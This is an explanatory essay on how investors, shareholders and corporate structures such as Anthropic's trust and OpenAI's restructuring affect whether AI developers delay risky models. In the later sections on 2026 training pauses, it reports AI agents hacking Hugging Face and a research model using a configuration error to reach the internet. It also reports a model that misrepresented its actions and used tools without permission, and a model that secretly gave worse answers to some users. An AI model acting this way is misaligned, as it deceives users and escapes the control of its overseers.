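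Experts nevertheless consider competition between developers or countries a serious risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated it among the five most severe of 24 risks from AI and, on average, gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A financial loss of $100 billion is enough to count as a catastrophe. Assuming practical countermeasures, the experts put the chance below 10% for competition but still above 10% for AI's dangerous capabilities. They seem to think that competition is one of the easier dangers to reduce.

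### How people behave in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a game of this kind for at least five rounds. Each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round.

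A player who won or tied risked a setback, and the risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which she had chosen Unsafe. If she had chosen it in every round, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on her group. In the 90% group, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 45% risk.

The main analysis covered 338 people from 172 pairs. Players chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and their attitude to risk, measured in a separate test, didn't predict their choices. Before running the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that people who like risk would choose Unsafe more often.

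The clearest other pattern was that players copied their opponents. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% of the time after an opponent did.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by roughly a quarter, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just played Unsafe, the estimates suggest that being ahead may have made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

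The game also differs greatly from running a real company. Unsafe players endangered only themselves, while a careless developer can endanger everyone. The game had no investors, customers or safety teams, and no player had spent years building a company. Every player had exactly one rival, so the experiment cannot show whether competition makes people take more risks. Its most useful result for AI is that players copied each other, because developers watch each other closely and a company that sees a rival skip a precaution may well do the same.

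### The Bard demonstration

A well-known example of shareholders reacting to an AI race is from February 2023, two months after ChatGPT became popular. Google announced its chatbot Bard on February 6. An advertisement included an answer from Bard that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake on February 8, and Alphabet's shares fell by almost 8% that day, reducing its market value by about $100 billion.

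It is unclear why investors sold. They may have thought Google had rushed out an unreliable product, in which case the lesson for managers was to be more careful. They may instead have worried that Google was falling behind, since Microsoft had shown off a version of its search engine built on OpenAI's technology the day before. Fear for Google's search business probably explains most of the fall, because one wrong answer about a telescope doesn't by itself justify a $100 billion loss in value.

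The fall in the share price cannot have caused Google to release Bard, because Google had already said it would do so within weeks. It opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March, as planned. Any effect on later decisions is guesswork.

Google's rush to answer ChatGPT in 2023 is better evidence for the fear of falling behind than for the need for capital. Google was making enormous profits from advertising and could pay for its own chips, so it didn't need to release a product to raise money.

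### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023, when Anthropic was worth about $4 billion, it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Anthropic's statement that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if safeguards had not kept up. The policy also let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the commitment to pause with regular risk reports and safety goals that it calls ambitious but nonbinding.

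Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument is that if only the most careful developer stopped, the least careful ones would be left in the lead, which is almost exactly the reasoning in the race model. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, largely agreed and noted that Anthropic had not weakened any of its existing safeguards. But it warned that companies that had modelled their policies on Anthropic's might now drop their commitments too.

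Critics suspect that money had more to do with it. Anthropic had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion earlier the same month. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, PitchBook calculated that the later valuation of $965 billion made sense only if revenue reached $345–450 billion by 2030, and a company that has promised such growth would find it hard to promise to stop. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* presents the policy changes alongside the rising valuations but acknowledges that this doesn't prove one caused the other.

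The dates are even weaker evidence. Anthropic's valuation rose so fast that it would have been far above the 2023 figure whenever the company changed its policy. The February funding round also closed 12 days before Anthropic dropped the pledge, so its investors invested while the pledge was still in force. They may have known that the change was coming, or they may never have believed that the company would stop. Investor emails, board minutes or sworn testimony could settle the question, but neither critic offers any.

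Kaplan's explanation and the critics' partly overlap. Google could pay for its own chips, but OpenAI needed investors' money to advance so quickly. That money made Anthropic's pledge harder to keep, even if no Anthropic shareholder ever mentioned the pledge.

Anthropic could still slow down after removing the pledge. In June it argued for keeping the option of a worldwide pause, provided its main rivals verifiably paused too. thezvi reads the prospectus as confirming that Anthropic will not slow down alone. But The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that the company had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, so it still sometimes accepts delays that its policy doesn't require.

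### Founders, governments and customers

Anthropic's founders might have wanted to move fast even without pressure from investors. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described the company's belief that it can lead on safety only if it builds advanced models itself. In 2025, Dario Amodei told Big Technology, for *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, that he was "one of the most bullish" people about how fast AI would improve. Someone with these beliefs would raise as much money as possible and spend it on chips, so the fundraising is partly a result of the founders' convictions. But once they have signed contracts for the chips, they have to pay even if they change their minds.

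American developers time their releases to answer each other. Dagens PS reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was meant to counter the success of OpenAI's Astra. Rivalry with China is a popular explanation for fast releases, particularly in Washington, but it doesn't explain this timing. If beating China were the main goal, developers could train powerful models for the government without selling each new version to the public. The rivalry does help explain why the government hasn't forced developers to slow down. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the White House withdrew a stricter draft of its executive order on AI because it feared slowing the race with China.

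Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Anthropic said he was talking about future models that could fully automate AI research, not models like this one. The distinction makes sense, but it also leaves the company free to keep selling new models until it decides that one is dangerous enough to warrant slowing down.

Customer demand explains a lot of the spending. By September 2026, customers who had used Claude a year earlier were together spending about $900 for every $100 they had spent then, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic would need far more computing power to meet this demand even if it never trained another model. But demand is hard to separate from investor pressure, since growing demand is why investors pay such high prices for the shares.

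One way to separate the need for capital from the fear of falling behind is to compare similar decisions made with and without investors. In February 2019, OpenAI, then a nonprofit with no shareholders, withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 because it thought people might misuse it. It released the full model that November, after setting up a company that could take investments and receiving $1 billion from Microsoft. Investor pressure may have influenced the release, but OpenAI had always planned to release the model in stages and had found little sign of misuse in the meantime.

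Anthropic made a similar decision in April 2026 with its model Mythos, which was very good at finding security holes. It gave only about forty companies access, although investors had put $30 billion into Anthropic two months earlier. It waited until June to offer everyone a model of the same class, with extra safeguards. Having shareholders evidently didn't force it to release Mythos to the public immediately. Two cases are limited evidence, though, and both companies may have found it easier to be careful because no rival was yet selling anything comparable.

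### Whether customers reward safety

Anthropic argues that safety is good for business. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Amodei's argument that companies want models that are easy to control and understand. The prospectus also says that building reliable and secure AI is a shared responsibility and that "the market will reward it". If this is right, the race model's assumption that every precaution is a cost is wrong, and investors who want profits should want safety too.

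The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the company lost a $200 million contract. By late May, its valuation had risen from $380 billion to $965 billion.

But Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first quarter and the second, which would have raised its value with or without the dispute. The lost contract was worth less than 1% of its revenue for the first nine months of the year. In its prospectus, Anthropic treats the dispute as a risk. It warns that customers may delay or cancel purchases or demand more protection in their contracts, Nolan reports. At most, the case suggests that a fast-growing company can afford to refuse a large customer.

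*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* distinguishes safety that customers can see from safety they can't. A refusal that ends up in court gets a lot of attention, but hardly anyone seemed to care when SaferAI, which rates developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. The essay says that investors didn't price in the lower rating. This is hard to prove, because nobody knows what Anthropic would have been worth with a better one, but the company's value was multiplying, so the rating didn't hurt it much.

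Customers also want some kinds of safety much more than others. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its data or delete its files. It has little commercial reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger build a biological weapon, because most of the harm would fall on others. These kinds of safety can overlap, since a model that reliably follows instructions is less likely to cause serious harm on its own. But a developer could fully satisfy the bank and still not know whether its next model would hide its objectives during testing.

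Anthropic itself seems less sure in the details of the prospectus. According to Wang and Soni, it calls safety work "resource-intensive" and says the return is uncertain. It also warns investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less careful competitors, which is an assumption of the race model.

In the week in July that Anthropic sampled, about 6% of its research computing went to safety. That may be enough, because some safety work depends more on skilled people than on chips. If pressure from investors were reducing safety work, the share would probably fall as the commitments grew, but a figure for a single week cannot show whether it has.

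Customers can quickly punish a developer when they discover something they dislike. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed deep in a 319-page document that its model Fable 5 would secretly give worse answers to users who appeared to be using it to develop a competing frontier model. Researchers found the passage within hours, and about a day later Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. Outsiders have no comparable way to check how carefully a developer trains a model before release. Large customers could give developers a reason to care about a score like SaferAI's by requiring a minimum safety rating in their contracts.

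## Whether shareholders can overrule a decision to delay

If Anthropic postpones a model for three months of extra testing, its shareholders have no legal right to order the release. In American companies, the board of directors runs the business, usually through the managers it appoints. Shareholders influence the board mainly by electing directors, but they can also vote on proposals at the annual meeting and sue directors who breach their duties. At most frontier developers, the founders or a nonprofit can outvote everyone else in important votes.

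Investors also have informal power. They can refuse to invest more, sell their shares, complain privately to managers or lobby the government. Employees who own shares can threaten to leave, which may worry a developer's managers more than anything an outside shareholder could do.

### What the law requires of directors

American law generally lets directors give up short-term profit, although many people believe it obliges them to make as much money as possible for shareholders as soon as possible. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts apply the business judgment rule. Under this rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision, even one that loses money, if the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. In a 1989 case about the media company Time, Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors generally don't have to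 abandon a long-term plan for a short-term gain to shareholders.

Suppose a delay costs Alphabet $5 billion of profit, but its directors estimate a 2% chance that releasing the model now would cause an accident costing the company $400 billion. The delay avoids an expected loss of $8 billion, so it is good for shareholders too. If the directors made these estimates honestly and carefully, they would very probably win a shareholder lawsuit over the delay, even if the estimates turned out to be wrong.

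The directors of an ordinary company must ultimately connect their decisions to shareholders' interests. In 2010 a Delaware judge refused to let the people who controlled Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, defend a measure they had taken against a minority shareholder solely on the grounds that it benefited the site's users. An Alphabet director who justified a delay by citing the risk of lawsuits and lost customers would be quite safe legally, but one who said the delay would make shareholders permanently poorer and was good for humanity would be on weak legal ground.

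Shareholders can also sue directors for being too careless. After contaminated ice cream from the Texas company Blue Bell killed three people, Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit go ahead in 2019 because the board seemed to have had no system for monitoring food safety. An AI developer's directors might face a similar claim if they never asked about the safety of its models. But these cases are hard to win, and shareholders usually bring them after the damage is done.

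### What a public benefit corporation changes

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' "pecuniary interests", the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and its stated public benefit of developing advanced AI responsibly, according to the prospectus as quoted by Financial Express. The directors can therefore openly choose a delay that makes shareholders poorer. The prospectus warns that Anthropic may make decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggests that some investors might pay less for the shares as a result.

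Under Delaware law, only shareholders, not the public, can sue directors for failing to strike the required balance. In a listed company, they need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares, so even a fairly small fund could qualify. The fund would then have to show that the directors were badly informed or had a conflict of interest, or that no sensible person would have made their decision.

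A person injured by an AI system can still sue over the injury, but she can't sue on the grounds that the directors gave her interests too little weight. The legal form therefore does much more to protect directors who want to delay a release than to force reluctant directors to delay one.

### Who has the votes at Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of shares, and as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes, only one was for sale in the flotation. The table draws on thezvi and on NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*:

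| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, staff and founders | One per share |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | None on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |
| F | The seven founders, who share a single share | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors |

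The founders hold their special share through Founder LLC, where each has one vote, so four of them can decide how to cast 50.1% of the votes on shareholder proposals and on the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Issuing more shares doesn't dilute this percentage, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options, which makes their majority larger. The arrangement was meant to help insulate them from pressure by outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

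The trust has no financial stake in the company. Anthropic says the trustees, who include the former central banker Ben Bernanke, hold no equity and don't share in the profits. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, but they can elect and remove a majority of the directors, who can dismiss him. One of the trust's four board seats requires additional approval, so the trust can freely choose only three directors.

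The trust has had a majority of directors for only a short time. Kingston, a business ethics professor, dates the majority to 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. In May, another of the trust's directors resigned. The seat was still empty in early October, when loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. If the trust's three remaining directors had wanted to stop a release and the other three had disagreed, he would have had the deciding vote.

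### A delayed release, step by step

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model in March 2027. In February its Frontier Red Team, which looks for abilities that could help hackers, finds that the model can break into systems that earlier models couldn't. The safety staff ask for 90 more days of testing, but the sales staff have already promised the model to customers.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer can delay a release without shareholders' approval. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, they judge whether the risk assessment and release plan are adequate. If they want to go ahead mainly because rivals' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. A release justified on other grounds doesn't need this approval, although the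 board could still intervene.

If Amodei wants to release the model and the trust's four directors object, they can outvote the other three and order him to wait. If he wants to wait, only the board can overrule him, and the trust's directors seem unlikely to vote for that. Investors who prefer speed therefore need to persuade the founders, or at least one of the directors chosen by the trust, which has no money at stake.

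Suppose Anthropic waits, misses its revenue target and loses 20% of its market value. A fund manager could vote against the three directors the trust doesn't choose, or submit a proposal, but the founders would outvote her in both cases. She could sue over the delay, but she would almost certainly lose unless Anthropic had misled investors about it. She could also sell her shares, which might lower the price further but wouldn't reduce Anthropic's cash.

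Google may have more influence than any fund, even though its Anthropic shares carry no general voting rights. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If the delay made Anthropic miss a target, Google might be able to withhold money just when Anthropic had less revenue.

Sharma recommends that boards work out in advance what a 90-day delay would cost, including computing bills and obligations to customers. Anthropic's compute commitments for the next year average about $17 billion per 90 days, which it could easily pay from its cash even without Google's $30 billion.

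Employees might be harder to ignore. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 staff own $232 billion of equity. A 20% fall in its value would cost them about $46 billion, or almost $9 million each on average, though early employees would lose far more than recent ones. Employees also see their managers every day, and some of them would be doing the extra safety tests.

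The same structure makes it just as hard for shareholders to demand caution. If the founders and the board wanted to release a model that most investors considered dangerous, those investors would lose every vote too.

### Whether the founders could remove the trust

Critics doubted the trust long before Anthropic listed. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the company's outside lawyers explained that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust, as a "failsafe" against the trustees, and that the required majority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that nobody could assess this provision without knowing the size of the majority, and that Amazon and Google might own enough shares to reach it.

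Three years later, outsiders still couldn't check the trust's rules. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* complained that the trust could block important decisions under rules Anthropic had not disclosed. Four days later, the company filed the trust agreement with its prospectus.

The current rules address part of the criticism. According to NPR, dissolving the trust requires approval from all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Any one founder can therefore block a dissolution, and Amazon and Google can't force one by themselves.

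But the rules offer much less protection if the founders agree. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a fight over whether to delay a model for more tests, founders and employees could "ally against the trustee". thezvi also thinks founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust is therefore a strong barrier to outside investors and a useful check on founders who disagree, but a weak check on founders who agree and have their employees' support.

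Outside shareholders would also struggle to defend the trust. Sharma explains that to enforce the trust agreement in court, they must have held 10% of the relevant votes for at least a year and must keep that stake until the case ends. At the offer price, the stake would be worth roughly $100 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders can also go to court, but the company and the founders are the most likely opponents in such a case.

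Another criticism is about the trustees' expertise. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, as the members of the board's safety and risk committee. People with these backgrounds can ask good questions and hire experts, but they would depend heavily on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a model was hiding something.

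Some former allies have lost confidence in Anthropic as a whole. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) reports that former employees and others who know the company say it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center". On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that models were safe, and said, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure."

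The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, so they personally have less to gain from a high share price than their stakes of more than $20 billion each suggest. They might still want a high price to benefit the causes they support. No public dispute between the founders and the trust has yet tested the arrangement, and a promise made on the day of a record flotation is weak evidence of what they would do if the company had two bad quarters.

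### Sam Altman's dismissal and return

In November 2023, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains. On 17 November, four of the six directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. No shareholder could veto the decision, but five days later the board agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

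The venture funds that had invested in OpenAI wanted Altman back but had no votes. Some considered suing, although OpenAI had told investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Their best threat was to stop investing. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the deal in doubt.

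Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board and learned of Altman's dismissal only shortly before the public did. Its power came from supplying OpenAI's computing and being able to hire OpenAI's staff. On 20 November, Microsoft announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new AI team at Microsoft.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. If the staff had left, the board would still have controlled OpenAI, but the company would have had few employees.

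The employees' threat to quit was probably decisive, and Microsoft made it believable by offering them jobs. The other investors seem to have mattered less, except that the planned share sale gave employees a financial reason to want Altman back. Money may not have been their main motive, since many were also loyal to him and the board had barely explained why it fired him.

Altman's dismissal and return are a poor example of investors overruling a delay. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal and found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. Formal power also had some effect, since Altman accepted the review as part of his return and didn't regain his board seat until March 2024.

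During the dispute, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. TIME reports that he firmly said no. He was right that Anthropic has a different legal structure, but no structure can stop employees from resigning. They would be most likely to revolt if the trust's directors overruled a popular chief executive, and much less likely if he had chosen the delay himself.

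### OpenAI after the restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, while employees and other investors held the rest. Despite its minority stake, the Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them, and Microsoft could not elect any even if it owned a majority of the shares.

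The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee that can stop the company from releasing a model. Under agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. On paper, this is stricter than the rule for Anthropic's directors, who must balance mission and shareholder interests. The agreements also give public officials a role in enforcement, whereas Anthropic relies on its shareholders, founders and trustees.

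The main weakness is that most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began. Directors who approve a risky release at the company are unlikely to reverse that decision at the Foundation. OpenAI still depends on its employees and on investors' money, so the informal pressures of 2023 remain.

### Founder control at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Founders of listed companies often keep control through shares with extra votes. If a founder owns 13 of 100 shares and his carry ten votes each while the rest carry one, he has 130 votes and everyone else has 87, so he controls 60% of the votes with 13% of the shares. Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta is very close to this. At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have slightly more than half of the votes, but neither has a majority alone, so outside shareholders could win a vote if one founder joined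 them.

The Straits Times notes that the flotation of SpaceX also concentrated power in its founder, Elon Musk. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, where a 2025 law lets listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the shares, that shareholders must own before they can sue directors on the company's behalf. At the offer price, 3% of SpaceX was worth about $53 billion.

Zuckerberg and Musk can each ignore investors who want faster releases, much as Anthropic's founders can. Other shareholders therefore can't overrule a decision to delay at any of these companies as long as the people in control support it. Unlike Anthropic's founders, neither man has to persuade six co-founders, and neither of their companies has an independent trust that elects most of its directors. If Musk preferred to release a model early, no other shareholder could outvote him.

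### Shareholder proposals on AI

Under the federal rules in force in 2025, anyone who had held $25,000 of a listed company's shares for a year, or $2,000 for three years, could normally put a proposal to the annual meeting. Most proposals are advisory, so the board may ignore them even if they pass. Companies can also exclude proposals about their ordinary business, which would probably include a demand to release a particular model by a particular date. In November 2025 the SEC's staff announced that they would stop ruling on most requests to exclude proposals during the 2025–2026 season, so companies could leave proposals out with less risk that the regulator would object.

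The best-supported AI proposals at large technology companies have asked for information:

| Company and meeting | Request | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, February 2024 | A report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 37.5% |
| Netflix, June 2024 | A similar report | About 43% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | A report on the risks of how it obtains data to train AI | About 36% |

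All three failed, but these are high figures for proposals that management opposed. The votes are weak evidence that shareholders want developers to slow down, because an investor might vote for such a report to learn about copyright lawsuits or harm to the company's reputation. None of the three proposals asked for a delay or an estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

No founder controls Apple, Netflix or Microsoft, so the vote totals are a reasonable guide to what their investors thought. At Meta, the totals would understate other investors' support for a proposal that Zuckerberg opposed. If he cast 60% of the votes against it and it received 15% overall, then 37.5% of the other votes (15/40) were in favour. Even if every other shareholder voted for it, it would lose by 60% to 40%.

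Large funds disagreed about the Apple proposal. Norway's sovereign wealth fund and the British manager Legal & General supported it, but the biggest American index-fund managers, who vote on behalf of many universal owners, rarely support proposals of this kind. In the year to June 2024, BlackRock backed about 4% of environmental and social proposals worldwide, and Vanguard's funds backed none of about 400 at American companies.

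Meta's experience with another safety issue suggests that such proposals can be financially sensible and still fail. According to The Straits Times, activist shareholders spent years trying to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company pushed back. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. Shareholders other than Zuckerberg had to bear most of that cost, but they had never had enough votes to make him act sooner.

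## How investors responded when developers delayed or paused

Several developers held back work over safety concerns in the second half of 2026, which offers a test of whether investors always reward speed. If they do, a developer that stops training or cancels a release should struggle to raise money, and AI shares should fall whenever developers become more cautious.

### What the developers held back

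OpenAI paused training twice after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July. The first pause, in August, lasted two weeks. Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports that OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly from the internet, monitored its most capable models more closely, and kept its largest planned training run on hold after the two weeks ended. In early September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

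The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October. The company's statement, quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, mentions only training and internal use of the models, so customers could presumably keep using the models they were paying for.

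During this pause, OpenAI also cancelled the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* adds that the model misrepresented its actions to users more often than earlier versions and used outside tools without asking permission.

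Customers would dislike both faults, so cancelling the release may have been good for business too. OpenAI also had a legal reason to be careful, because Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training, so it didn't lose everything it had spent. But Anthropic released its own new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day the cancellation became public.

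Other developers also held back work. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise) for several weeks. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Neither case is much evidence of how investors respond, because Anthropic had no share price yet and Meta's depends mostly on its advertising business.

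On 12 September, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, although Anthropic was about to go public. According to Hindustan Times, he promised to give outside evaluators the same access to models that Anthropic's employees have, and proposed regulation and voluntary cooperation between developers. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days later.

Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and announced on the same day that OpenAI would not list in 2026, because it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". This was less of a sacrifice because OpenAI had already indicated that it probably wouldn't be ready until 2027.

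### What a short pause costs

A training pause delays income from future models but doesn't stop sales of existing ones. If an 11-day pause delayed all of a company's future profits by the same amount of time, and investors wanted a return of 10% a year, the company's value would fall by about 0.3%, or $4 billion for a company worth $1.4 trillion. A three-month delay would lower its value by about $33 billion, and a one-year delay by about $127 billion.

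These figures don't include losses from customers leaving for a rival during the delay. If a late model permanently reduced the company's profits by 5%, that alone would cost it $70 billion. The main danger of a long pause is therefore losing customers, and an agreement between all developers to slow down would remove much of that danger.

Permanent safety measures can set a developer back more than a pause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. If a company monitored everything it ran and couldn't get more chips, monitoring would take up a sixth of its computing power, equivalent to stopping for 61 days a year. OpenAI's two pauses together lasted about 25 days. OpenAI monitors only its most capable models this way, so it loses less than a sixth of its computing power, but the loss continues every year.

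### The first trading day after Amodei's call

Amodei published his essay on a Saturday, so investors could first react on Monday, 14 September. The table combines figures from RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026), The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026), Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) and, for SoftBank, Al Bayan's *موجة بيعية تضرب أسهم الذكاء الاصطناعي*:

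| Shares | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|
| SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI | About −10% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (chip makers) | −5.9% |
| Nvidia | −3.3% |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% |
| S&P 500 communication services, including Alphabet and Meta | +2.8% |
| Dow Jones U.S. Software Index | +3.3% |

The pattern makes more sense if investors expected developers to buy fewer chips. A sudden increase in their fear of extinction would have given them no particular reason to prefer Alphabet to Nvidia. In Roytburg (2026), *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, the analyst Gil Luria explains that if progress slowed, Microsoft, Amazon and Google could stop building data centres and collect the returns on those they already had. Amazon's cash flow rose in a similar way when it built fewer warehouses after the pandemic. Slower progress could also help software companies by giving them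 more time. Investors had feared that AI would disrupt these companies' businesses, as Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026) notes.

Not all investors gain from faster AI development. Many were already worried that AI companies were spending too much. Adam Crisafulli, head of the advisory firm Vital Knowledge, told CBS News that the pace of spending was "absolutely not sustainable" (*Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*). Shareholders who agree with him might welcome a slowdown even if they have never thought about AI safety.

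That same Monday, Brent crude oil came close to $110 a barrel, and the yield on 10-year US government bonds briefly reached 5% for the first time since 2023, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 9/14/2026* (2026). Traders saw a nearly 90% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that week. Expensive oil and higher rates could explain a general fall in share prices, but they don't explain well why chip makers fell while software companies rose.

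Chip shares can also fall this much without any safety news. The Associated Press's *AI stocks sink and drag markets lower worldwide* reports that AMD fell 6.5% and Intel 9.7% on 7 July after excellent results from Samsung failed to satisfy investors. If an index's daily moves are normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 3%, it will fall by 6% or more about six times a year. A single Monday's fall is therefore much weaker evidence than an event study of many dates.

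A week later, chip shares led the Nasdaq to a record close. STL.News' *Stock Market Today* (2026) attributes the rise partly to renewed enthusiasm for AI, but oil prices and bond yields had also fallen. The recovery is no better evidence of how investors reacted to Amodei's call than the original fall was.

### The days after the Hugging Face attack

The attack was a more direct warning about AI than Amodei's essay, but share prices hardly seemed to react. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The Nasdaq fell 1.4% the next day, and the chip index closed 20.2% below its June peak, but the index had started falling weeks before the disclosure. A strategist quoted in The Business Times' *US stocks* blamed "chip fatigue" after prices had risen too far.

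OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack, which Nusca (2026) covered in *Fortune Tech* as an "oopsie". The next day the S&P 500 fell 0.14% and the chip index rose 0.4%, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street indices dip with technology earnings, rising oil in focus*. Investors were waiting for results from Alphabet and Tesla, and oil had reached a six-week high. RTTNews' *Major U.S. Stock Indexes Finish Choppy Trading Day In Negative Territory* (2026) reports that software shares fell 2.5% that day. Chip and software shares also moved in opposite directions on 14 September, so that split may have been less unusual than it looked.

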